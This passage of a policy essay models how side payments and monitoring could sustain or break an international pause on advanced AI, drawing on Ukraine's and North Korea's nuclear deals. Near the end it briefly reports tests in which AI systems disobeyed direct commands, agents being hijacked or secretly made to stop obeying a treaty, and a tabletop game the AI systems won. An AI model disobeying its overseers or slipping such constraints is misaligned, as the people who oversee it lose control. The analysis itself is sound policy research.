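After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, with about 1,900 strategic warheads (Pifer, 2011, *The Trilateral Process*). According to Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, the government was willing to give them up but wanted three things settled first: protection for its borders, help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers, and payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute into reactor fuel.

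Ukraine and Russia tried to settle the matter by themselves. In September 1993 their presidents announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, that included reactor fuel as compensation. It collapsed almost at once, partly because Ukrainian politicians thought President Leonid Kravchuk had conceded too much for what Ukraine would get.

The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Under it, within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

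The Russian ministry responsible for the fuel could not afford to start making it, so the United States advanced Russia $60 million and later deducted that amount from what it owed for Russian uranium. The loan solved a timing problem at little lasting cost to the United States. A model that compared only Russia's and Ukraine's total gains would not capture this problem, because both countries could gain from the exchange and still be unable to begin it.

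The presidents put two promises in private letters because both were too sensitive to publish. Kravchuk agreed to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, but feared the reaction in parliament if the date became known. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for smaller warheads that Russia had removed in 1992, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Russia later agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, though American officials had pointed out that it had little prospect of collecting such debts anyway.

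Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March 1994 and was receiving fuel by April. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt threatened to stop the last warhead transfers, but the two governments settled it, and the final trains left a day before the deadline.

Ukraine's parliament nearly prevented the deal. In November 1993 it approved the underlying arms treaty on the condition that Ukraine eliminate only 42% of the warheads. According to the Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*, American officials admitted that Kravchuk had agreed to similar measures twice before and reneged, but they said the text of the January deal answered the parliamentary opposition's objections. The opposition's leader still called the deal a shameful surrender. Three weeks after the deal, parliament dropped its conditions by 260 votes to 3.

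Ukraine might well have disarmed without the payments, though perhaps later. In 1990 it had declared that it intended to become free of nuclear weapons, many of the warheads and missiles were near the end of their service life, and keeping them would have damaged its relations with the West. Pifer thinks keeping the arsenal would have been too great a burden for Ukraine. The failure at Massandra also suggests that reactor fuel alone was not enough, and the later deal added American money and involvement as well as security assurances.

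These assurances turned out to be the weakest part of the compensation. The United States chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" implied a binding commitment like the one it gives its NATO allies. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose, but they did not promise to fight for it.

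The fuel exchange worked because each side could stop if the other did, but the security assurances had to last long after Ukraine had given up its warheads. Ukraine had none left to withhold when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Pifer wrote in 2011 that the weapons would have given Ukraine little or no benefit, since few people at the time of the deal expected a major war with Russia. The invasion makes that judgement harder to accept, although nobody can know whether Ukraine could have maintained the arsenal or deterred Russia with it.

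### North Korea: two reactors and a freeze

The *Agreed Framework* (1994) between the United States and North Korea ended an 18-month crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. It arranged the exchange in stages:

1. North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and related plants within a month, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the freeze.
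2. Fuel oil deliveries would begin within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea gave up.
3. A consortium would build a significant part of two light-water reactors, a type that American officials considered less useful for making weapons.
4. North Korea would then let the IAEA check all its nuclear material, including what it had produced in the past.
5. The consortium would deliver the key nuclear components, and North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete.

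The target date for the reactors was 2003. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in 1995. South Korea and Japan took on nearly all of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion, and the United States was mainly responsible for the oil.

The oil deliveries were often late. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons by July 1999 at a cost of $222 million. In some months it delivered nothing, and in October 1996 it delivered over a fifth of a year's supply. North Korea complained that it could not plan around such shipments. Large deliveries were also hard to unload at its ports, and the delays cost KEDO about $3 million.

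KEDO installed meters at the seven plants that burned the oil, but power cuts interfered with them, and nobody monitored the oil in storage or on its way to the plants. American officials thought North Korea might have misused about 5% of the oil. GAO reported that the United States had other ways to check, and that the State Department saw no clear evidence of significant diversion.

The trouble with payment came largely from politics in the donor countries. In 1995 the American secretary of state told Congress he expected to need $20–30 million a year because other countries would pay the rest, but they gave much less than he hoped. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) records a hearing at which senators asked why KEDO was tens of millions of dollars in debt. Almost nine months into the delivery year, KEDO had supplied 152,000 of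 the 500,000 tons it owed. The subcommittee's chairman said North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium plant because KEDO had fallen behind.

The agreement broke down in late 2002. According to KEDO, its board stopped the oil shipments after reports that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second way to make material for bombs. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its frozen plants. KEDO suspended the reactor project in 2003 and ended it in 2006, a few months before North Korea's first nuclear test.

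KEDO blamed North Korea for failing to take the required steps. If the reports of enrichment were correct, North Korea had also broken its promise to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. But the *Agreed Framework* put off full inspections until much of the reactor project was complete, so North Korea could keep to the freeze while secretly working on enrichment. By 1999 the two sides had not yet agreed on a delivery schedule for the reactors, and North Korea had some reason to doubt that they would arrive. A secret programme could have been a plan to cheat from the start or a precaution in case the United States failed to deliver them, and the order of events does not show which.

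The payments still appear to have delayed North Korea's plutonium programme. A State Department official told the Senate in 1998 that the plants remained frozen and that inspectors were continuously present. Without the agreement, North Korea could have run its small reactor and finished two larger ones. Sanctions or war might also have stopped the programme, at a much higher cost and risk. But North Korea could restart the plants, and in 2007 the United States began supplying fuel oil again in return for North Korea freezing and disabling them (Manyin and Nikitin, 2008).

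### What a model needs to know about delivery

A model that treats each of these payments as a single transfer would miss most of what went wrong. It would first need to include the order of delivery. Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads and fuel over the same months, so neither had to trust the other with everything at once. North Korea gave up plutonium production immediately in return for reactors due nine years later.

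Dividing a payment into smaller parts reduces how much each party has at risk at one time. Suppose a state gives up something worth 30 to it in return for goods worth 40, and the goods always arrive first. In a single exchange, it could gain 30 by keeping both, so it would comply only if good relations afterwards were worth at least 30 to it. If the parties split the exchange into ten equal parts, it could gain only 3 by cheating on the last one, so good relations would need to be worth only 3. If they were worth less, the other party would expect the state to cheat on the last part and would withhold that delivery. Each earlier part could then fail for the same reason, as happens with cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model.

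Oil and skins are easy to divide, but a reactor produces no electricity until it is finished. In an AI agreement, a state could deliver chips in batches or provide access to a model month by month. Part of a training method, like part of a reactor, may be worth little.

Models usually include inspections of the state that has promised restraint. They also need to specify who checks the payer's deliveries and who decides what happens after a violation. Ukraine could watch Russia dismantle the warheads Ukraine had surrendered. The IAEA monitored North Korea's freeze, but the governments on KEDO's board, which were also the main donors, decided whether to keep supplying the oil. North Korea therefore had reason to distrust their decision.

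A model can represent the payer's domestic politics as the chance that a promised payment fails to arrive. If a legislature has a 90% chance of approving each year's payment, and each year's vote is independent, the chance of nine full years of payment is only about 39%. In the running example, a leader that needs a payment of 4 to join would demand about 4.4 if it expected one payment in ten to fail. The recipient's politics matter too, since Kravchuk could sign an agreement that his parliament then rejected, which cannot happen in a model with one decision-maker per state.

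Finally, a model has to specify what each side can undo if the agreement fails:

| Agreement | What could the payer withdraw? | Could the recipient undo its concession? |
|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Future skins | Yes, by sending its ships out again |
| Montreal Protocol | Future grants | Partly, though converting factories back would be expensive |
| Ukraine | Future fuel and aid, and the security assurances | No, once the warheads had gone |
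| North Korea | Future oil and the unfinished reactors | Yes, by restarting the frozen plants |

A pause in AI training resembles North Korea's freeze, because a state that keeps its chips and staff can resume training. This makes pausing less risky for the state that does it and less valuable to the state paying for it. Destroying data centres would be harder to reverse, so their owner would have reason to demand more compensation and to insist on receiving most of it before destroying the last one.

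## How an agreement can fail while leaders' view of the risk stays the same

North Korea's nuclear freeze collapsed amid late oil deliveries and reports of secret enrichment, not because anyone changed their mind about how dangerous nuclear weapons were. An AI agreement could fail in a similar way, even if every national leader remained as worried about a race as when it was signed.

An agreement can fail because a state values racing more than the agreement and refuses to sign. It can also fail later, if a state that signed willingly leaves or cheats because its strength, government or rivals have changed.

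An agreement can also fail because the leader grows more suspicious of cheating, even if its view of the risk stays the same. In the running example, the chance of catastrophe, p, is 0.2, the leader's chance of winning, q, is 0.7, and the agreement is worth 40 to each state. Suppose that if the follower raced in secret, the leader's chance of winning would fall to 0.5 and its payoff would be 0.8 · 0.5 · 100 − 20 = 20. If the leader thinks there is a chance s that the follower is racing in secret, staying in the agreement is worth 40 − 20s, while racing openly is worth 36. Once s exceeds 0.2, the leader does better by racing, although its estimate of p has not changed.

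### When the lead grows after signing

With q at 0.7, racing is worth 36 to the leader and 4 to the follower, so both sign without any payment. Suppose the agreement bans large training runs but lets both states keep building data centres, and the leader builds faster, raising its chance of winning a resumed race to 0.8. Racing would then be worth 44 to the leader and −4 to the follower, as in the earlier side-payment example. The agreement is worth 40 to the leader, so the leader leaves unless the follower pays it at least 4. Neither state has cheated, and both still put p at 0.2. At that p, the agreement fails without a payment once q passes 0.75.

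The follower would gladly pay, but if it doubts that q has risen, it may treat the demand for money as a bluff.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a similar disagreement before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A leader with a secret advance in AI would have the same difficulty, because proving that it had the advance could mean showing the follower how to copy it.

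### Why a promise to pay later may not be credible

Even if both states agree on q, they may be unable to arrange the payment. Suppose q is 0.8 and the follower promises to pay 4 at the end of the year. During the year, some of the leader's researchers take other jobs, and its chance of winning a resumed race falls to 0.74. Racing is then worth 39.2 to the leader, so it would stay in the agreement without a payment, and the follower has no reason to pay. A leader that foresees this will not sign today, when racing is worth 44.

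If the other state pays in advance instead, the leader could take the 4, race anyway and end with 48. Neither order of payment is safe, even though the two states would gain 40 in total from the agreement.

This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer the deal today, but it fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to. In the cases Fearon analyses, states have no private information and their motives never change. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

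Repeating the game does not help the gunslingers, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate, and the same may be true of AI. In RAND's repeated game, both countries stay cautious because each can threaten to accelerate later, but that threat is useless to a country whose rival has already won.

Fearon also works out when no division of the gains would be stable. Let p_f be one state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if the other does. Let c_A and c_B be the two states' costs of war, measured on the same scale. No peaceful settlement can enforce itself if

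p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

The running example has a similar limit. A state that breaks the agreement first gets 80f − 20, where f is its chance of winning with a head start. If f is 0.9 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, breaking first is worth 52 to the leader and 20 to the follower. The agreement is worth 80 in total, so a split of 55 and 25 would keep both states in. But if the follower's f is 0.7, breaking first is worth 36 to the follower. The two states would then need 88 in total to stay in, so no split of 80 is enough, even though both would prefer 40 each to an open race. A side payment cannot save this agreement, because it only moves part of the 80 from one state to the other. Faster detection could save it by shortening the head start.

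*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war, including preventive war, in which a state attacks before its rival grows stronger. Suppose both states expect the leader's q to rise from 0.7 to 0.95 within a year if the pause holds. Racing now is worth 4 to the follower. In a year it would be worth −16, and the leader could demand concessions that left the follower no better off than if it raced then.

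The leader would like to promise moderation, because a race now gives it only 36. But in a year it will have no reason to keep that promise. To stop the follower from racing now, the leader would have to pay it 20 in advance.

The speed of the shift matters because a state can pay only so much at once. Each rise of 0.01 in q costs the follower 0.8, so a leader that can afford 10 a year can compensate the follower for a rise of 0.125 a year. The leader could cover the rise from 0.7 to 0.95 over two years, but not in one.

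*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The states in these models could race instead of fighting, which would do them less harm at first but might end in catastrophe.

### The monitoring clock

An agreement can also fail while the visible gap between the two states stays the same. In Gan's model, both states stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts a secret programme later in the pause has more chips to run it on, so it catches up with the leader sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts at the beginning of the pause, about 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and about 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

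This shortens the time that the leader has to detect the programme and respond. Let w be this window in months, and m the average number of times per month that monitoring would reveal a secret advance. The chance of detecting it in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

With the payoffs already given for Gan's example (2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1 for the race that follows detection), cheating is worth 1 + 2.2 · e^(−mw) on average. It stops being better than obeying when

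m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each state 27m, and each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race. Neither will pay more than it gains, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two limits meet when

w = 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

With a shorter window, the states could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them:

| Months into the pause | Window, w | Monitoring needed, m | Payoff to each state after paying for it |
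|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so both states would refuse to continue at month 24. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

The date depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the limit would fall to month 10.9. A stock of chips that doubled every three months instead of every six would have the same effect. Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so the useful result is that the gap between the two limits narrows.

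Rivals that are more closely matched have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the baseline cost.

The model also assumes that a state gains a decisive advantage by overtaking its paused rival. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and the clock is much less important.

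The two states in this model cannot pay each other. At month 24, a simple transfer would not help, because together they gain 3 from the agreement and would have to spend 3.6 on monitoring. A deposit could do more. Suppose the follower deposits 1 with a third party and loses it if inspectors catch it cheating. The monitoring needed falls to

m = ln(3.2/2.5)/w ≈ 0.247/w,

and the shortest workable window falls from 6.9 to about 4.4 months. On Gan's figures for the follower's catch-up time, the agreement could then last until about month 30. This assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state and that the third party returns the money.

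Safety research can also extend the agreement. If the follower matches the leader's safety research throughout the pause, both have more to lose by ending it. Gan cuts the chance of catastrophe during a pause by about a third to reflect this research, which moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The states could instead tighten their monitoring as the pause goes on or agree to end it earlier.

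*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also argues that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a successful secret project grows with time. The plan would instead let AI advance slowly under joint control. In Gan's model, a scheduled restart similarly limits the damage from cheating, because a secret programme has less time to overtake.

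### Missed payments

An agreement that depends on payments can fail when a payment does not arrive. With q at 0.8, a leader that does not get its payment of 4 does better by racing.

The leader also has to guess why the follower missed a payment. The follower's legislature may have delayed the budget, or its government may be testing whether the leader will stay for less. Overlooking one missed payment saves the agreement if the budget was delayed, but encourages the follower to miss another if it was testing the leader. The leader therefore has some reason to react harshly even when it suspects that the budget was only delayed.

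The follower could deposit a year's payment with a third party, which would release it to the leader if the follower's budget passed late. North Korea had no similar reserve of oil when deliveries were late. A reserve would not solve the problem if the follower had decided to stop paying for good, but it would give the leader a year to find that out.

### Ratification and changes of government

Two heads of government may agree on the risk and on the terms of a deal but still be unable to get it approved at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with each other and with domestic groups whose approval they need. He called the set of deals those groups would approve a win-set. An international agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

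In the running example, with q at 0.8, the workable payments run from 4 to 44. Suppose the leader's legislature sees the pause as a concession and insists on at least 15, while the follower's legislature refuses to spend more than 10. No payment will pass both legislatures, even if everyone involved puts p at 0.2.

Putnam also separated deliberate defection from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator cannot get a promised deal ratified. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could be ratified at home, can even help a negotiator, who can say that the legislature would reject a less favourable deal. Both sides therefore have reason to exaggerate their difficulties at home, and each may mistake the other's real obstacles for a bargaining tactic.

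Friedman criticises Plan A for treating the United States as if its president could carry out such a deal alone. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress controls the money, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and courts would hear the companies' claims for compensation. A president might avoid a treaty vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could usually drop that more easily than a treaty.

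Powell identifies a related problem among domestic groups that cannot make binding promises to each other. Suppose q is 0.7 and the leading state as a whole gains 4 from the agreement, but its AI companies lose 15 and everyone else in the state gains 19. The government could pay the companies enough to cover their loss and still leave everyone else better off. But if the companies expect a later government to cancel the payments, they will fight the agreement now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against restraint.

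A change of government can end an agreement even if the new head of government agrees with the old one about the danger. Suppose q is 0.7 and a successor also puts p at 0.2 and the cost of catastrophe at 100, but values winning at 110. Racing is then worth

0.8 · 0.7 · 110 − 20 = 41.6,

which is more than 40. The successor leaves, although its risk belief is identical. An election could equally bring in someone who values winning less, but the other state has to plan for both possibilities.

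Friedman would start with narrow duties and concessions that states can reverse, supported by notice periods for withdrawal and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. A long notice period would give the other state time to prepare for a race or offer better terms, and would make a surprise exit less useful. But a government determined to race could ignore the notice period, so it mainly helps with governments that still care about keeping their word.

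### Violations that no government ordered

A national government may obey an agreement while local officials, companies or military units break it. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, some local governments protected their industries by under-reporting pollution. A regional government might similarly protect a successful AI company, and an American company might split a banned training run across several smaller data centres.

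Such violations become likely when there are many sites. If an agreement covers 50 data centres and each has a 2% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre may not be able to tell whether the government ordered it. In the earlier example, the leader does better by racing if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that the follower is secretly racing. One local violation could raise its estimate above 20%.

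In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that finding one secret data centre would raise suspicions that others exist. They suggest that the violating state could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. Help with monitoring equipment or training would make that easier for a government that lacks control over its own regions. A penalty alone might motivate such a government to act but would not enable it to do so.

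### New rivals and open hostility

A two-state agreement loses value if a third state starts developing advanced AI. Suppose there is a chance e that this newcomer builds superintelligence while the other two hold back, again with a 0.2 chance of catastrophe. Each member then loses the race and faces the danger anyway, so the agreement is worth

(1 − e) · 40 − e · 20 = 40 − 60e.

If q is 0.7 and the newcomer is too weak to win an open race, racing is still worth 36 to the leader, so the leader leaves the agreement once e exceeds about 6.7%. If e is 10%, the newcomer lowers the two members' combined payoff by 12 but can expect to gain only 6. The members could therefore pay it between 6 and 12 to stop, though this risks encouraging others.

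Barnett warns that if AI development spreads more widely, an agreement would have to satisfy more governments. He adds that the world may become more multipolar, with fewer states clearly aligned with the United States or China, so an agreement between those two would bring in fewer other countries.

War between the United States and China would be worse. Barnett argues that it would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and that the necessary channels would be extremely hard to rebuild even if leaders on both sides saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Each side might also want more powerful AI for the war. In the running example, this would raise the value of winning while p stayed at 0.2.

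Hostility also blocks the actions that could repair an agreement. A government is unlikely to send money or chips to an enemy, and it may expel the inspectors who could show that it is still complying. A neutral state could hold payments and carry messages if both sides had accepted that role before the crisis. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 might help with misunderstandings, but it provides no payments or compensation.

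### Can treaty-following AI make promises binding?

*Treaty-Following AI* notes that states behind in AI may distrust a leading state's promise to share the benefits, because the leader could break that promise as its advantage grew. The article proposes that states use AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents would follow their government's instructions but refuse to violate a chosen treaty, which the article suggests could make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable.

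The proposal seems most useful against violations that no government ordered. An agent that refuses to run a banned experiment for a ministry would also refuse to run it for a regional official. According to the article, ordinary AI agents could make this problem worse because they would have less reason than human officials to fear punishment or expose wrongdoing.

It does less about a government that openly decides to leave. When q rises to 0.8, people decide whether to race, which is worth 44, or stay, which is worth 40. The agents affect this choice only if leaving means losing them. If they did so much of the leader's research that losing them would cut q back to 0.74, racing would be worth 39.2 and the leader would stay. But the leader could keep ordinary agents in reserve or retrain the ones it has. The follower would then need to inspect every important AI system the leader uses,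 and much of the monitoring problem would return.

Payments are harder to secure than restraint. An agent can enforce a ban by refusing to act, but someone has to send a payment. Agents could refuse to work for a government that defaulted, or they could send the payment themselves if they controlled the money. The article envisages treaties that compel agents to act as well as constrain them. But a legislature would still have to give up control of the money in advance, and if it were willing to do that, it could already pay the money to a third party.

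The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private agents for later, although private companies build most advanced AI. It cites tests in which leading AI systems disobeyed direct commands, and warns that attackers can hijack agents. The article acknowledges that the proposal depends on solving these technical problems as well as legal and political ones.

Aarne and Petrie find a similar weakness in chips that block forbidden uses. These chips would prevent most violations directly, but a state that got around the controls could gain a large advantage because its rival would still be bound by them. A state that secretly made its agents stop obeying a treaty would be in the same position.

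### How far risk beliefs decide

None of these failures requires a change in risk beliefs, but beliefs affect how large a change an agreement can survive. In the running example, the leader stays without payment as long as 100 · (1 − p) · q − 100p is no more than 40. A higher p therefore lets q rise further:

| Leader's estimate of p | The leader leaves once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 |
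| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | It stays even if it is certain to win |

A national leader who put p at 0.3 would not leave, no matter how strong the state became. This is good support for the view that risk beliefs matter most. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also depends on governments judging a race more dangerous than the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result with a different model. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, with both worth 0. Let U be the value of winning, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and x the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. The agreement is stable when

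U · (1 − P) · x < 1.

With U at 1.5 and P at 0.1, x must be below 0.74. If P exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third in this case, the agreement is stable whatever x is. (The report prints this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from the inequality.)

They consider 10% a reasonable lower figure for P. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the danger should be greater without international coordination. But an agreement can fail in this model while P stays at 10%. If x rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the value of breaking the agreement rises from 0.945 to 1.08. The report suggests that a state behind in AI could offer concessions to the leading state, and here any concession worth more than 0.08 would be enough to keep the agreement in place.

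The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than their formula implies.

Stronger fear could also improve enforcement. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to act against violators. They might also accept inspections they would reject today. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

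Gan's results complicate this argument, because the states in his model enforce the agreement by threatening to race, and that threat fails if a race is too dangerous. In his simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the threat deters no one at first. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to work. The agreement is then possible until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

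In a version of the model where racing has a 28% chance of causing catastrophe, the threat of racing deters violations from the start. But the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only about three days at the baseline monitoring cost. Barnett's argument is stronger if states can punish a violator in ways other than racing, such as sanctions or an attack on its data centres.

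Friedman objects more broadly to treating refusal as a failure to understand the danger. Plan A suggests that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once it appreciates what superintelligence could do. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a less capable domestic AI industry. An international arrangement could expose sensitive research, limit military development and weaken the Party's control. American leaders might likewise understand the danger and refuse to let China catch up.

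Powell gives a historical case in which better information made a settlement less likely. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. The case shows that two governments can learn more about each other and find that they have less to agree on. The comparison with AI is loose, because an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides, whereas Britain and Germany faced no comparable shared danger.

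The running example can represent Friedman's objection as a loss from joining. Suppose q is 0.7 and the leader believes that inspections and shared control would reduce its payoff by 10 because it would lose independence. The agreement is then worth 30 to the leader. If it puts p at 0.2, it expects 36 from racing and refuses to sign. It would sign if it put p above about 0.235, or if the follower paid it 6. A leader that put p at 0.3 would accept a loss of up to 21 from reduced independence.

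Friedman gives good reasons to think both governments see real drawbacks in such an agreement, but he doesn't estimate how large they are. He also thinks some disagreements over relative power may leave no terms acceptable to both sides. In that case a payment could not help, and the two states would have to settle for a narrower agreement, such as one to notify each other of accidents or to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

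## What simulations and exercises have shown

Simulations and exercises can test whether players use cooperative actions, believe each other's offers and keep their promises. Five simulations, two played by people and three by language models, are relevant to whether cooperative actions could help an AI agreement. Only one includes a side payment in its design, and no player makes that payment.

### Who plays and what they can offer

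*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides up its AI research effort and takes up to two policy actions. The game has no set move for a side payment, but teams invent their own policy actions, so they could offer each other money, chips or research. A facilitator decides what each action achieves.

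The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, AI companies, safety researchers and AI systems. One participant has compared two of these games, one in which the United States sought a pause and one in which China did.

The other three simulations use language models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives models 1,535 short scenarios, such as two rival defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. A model makes one choice for each side without seeing the other side's choice. In some versions, the instructions add that the other side has offered a payment.

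A prototype simulation from 2026 models a race between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, with a language model from each company playing that company. A company can take up to two of seven actions a year, including buying computing power, lobbying its government and weakening a competitor. None of the seven actions lets a company pay or supply a rival. The simulation also includes the United States and China, but fixed rules and panels of language models control them, so no player negotiates for either country.

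In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each turn, a leader chooses from about 30 options, from total surrender through diplomatic posturing and conventional war to a full nuclear attack. The options include concessions, but Payne's outline of them mentions no payments.

| Simulation | What can one party give another? | What does a promise change? | Number of runs |
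|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Anything a team thinks of, if the facilitator accepts it | Whatever the facilitator decides | 43 games |
| AI Futures exercises | Whatever the players negotiate | What the other players then do | 2 games |
| GT-HarmBench | Nothing, though a model may read that it will receive a payment | Nothing in the payoffs used for scoring | 184,200 games with an added instruction |
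| Race between four companies | Messages | What the other companies expect | Dozens of games, three turns each |
| Nuclear crisis | Concessions | What the rival expects | 21 games, 329 turns |

### Agreements between human players

International agreements came up repeatedly in the Intelligence Rising games, as did doubts about whether they would last. Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually began when a government took control of its companies or formed a partnership with them. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list teams' theft of each other's AI models and secret research methods among the most common events in all the games.

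Some of these agreements may have failed because teams grew suspicious while still fearing a race as much as before, or because a team stopped taking the danger seriously. The facilitators' list of recurring patterns doesn't show which happened. To find out, facilitators would have to ask each team how serious it thought the danger was before and after an agreement collapsed.

One recurring bargain resembled a side payment. American companies and the American government often disagreed about using AI in autonomous weapons, and they settled these disputes with agreements over policy or resources. These deals were made within one country, where the government controls contracts and can enforce the law, so they are weak evidence about whether China and the United States could rely on each other to pay.

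The facilitators put more weight on an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy. They came to see this as critical to a good outcome, and they grew more willing to accept China winning an AI race if such an agreement protected Western states.

In Roussel and colleagues' game, this guarantee would lower W, the winner's advantage, because the loser would keep something it values. As with a promised share of the winnings, the winner gives up nothing in advance, so the guarantee depends on the winner keeping its word. An exercise that ends when someone builds the most advanced AI cannot test whether the winner would keep it.

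Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while Chinese teams were generally more consistent in trying to reduce the risks. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Because the same person often has to play both presidents, an exercise may give a misleading picture of how a new government would treat its predecessor's agreement.

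### When the follower asks for the pause

In the first AI Futures game, the United States had a capable government that was very worried about AI and led an agreement similar to Plan A. The pause held, and the human side won easily. In the second game, China had the capable, worried government, which considered both catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. No pause succeeded, and the AI systems won easily.

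The participant attributes the difference to bargaining leverage. If the United States proposes a pause and no deal is reached, it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of AI. China therefore has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer a leading country that isn't worried.

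This explanation partly fits the running example. Suppose the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05, it would sign for 31, and if the follower puts that chance at 0.2, it would pay up to 44, so the model allows a deal. But the follower must have something that the leader values at 31 or more. The formal model assumes that one state can transfer value to the other, while the exercise illustrates that a worried state may have nothing suitable to give.

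However, the United States was also very worried about AI in the first game and much less worried in the second. In the running example, a leader that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.25 would value racing at only 35 and would sign without payment. The leader's belief about the risk could therefore explain both results by itself. Separating its effect from that of leverage would require a third game, in which the leader is unworried and the follower has something valuable to trade.

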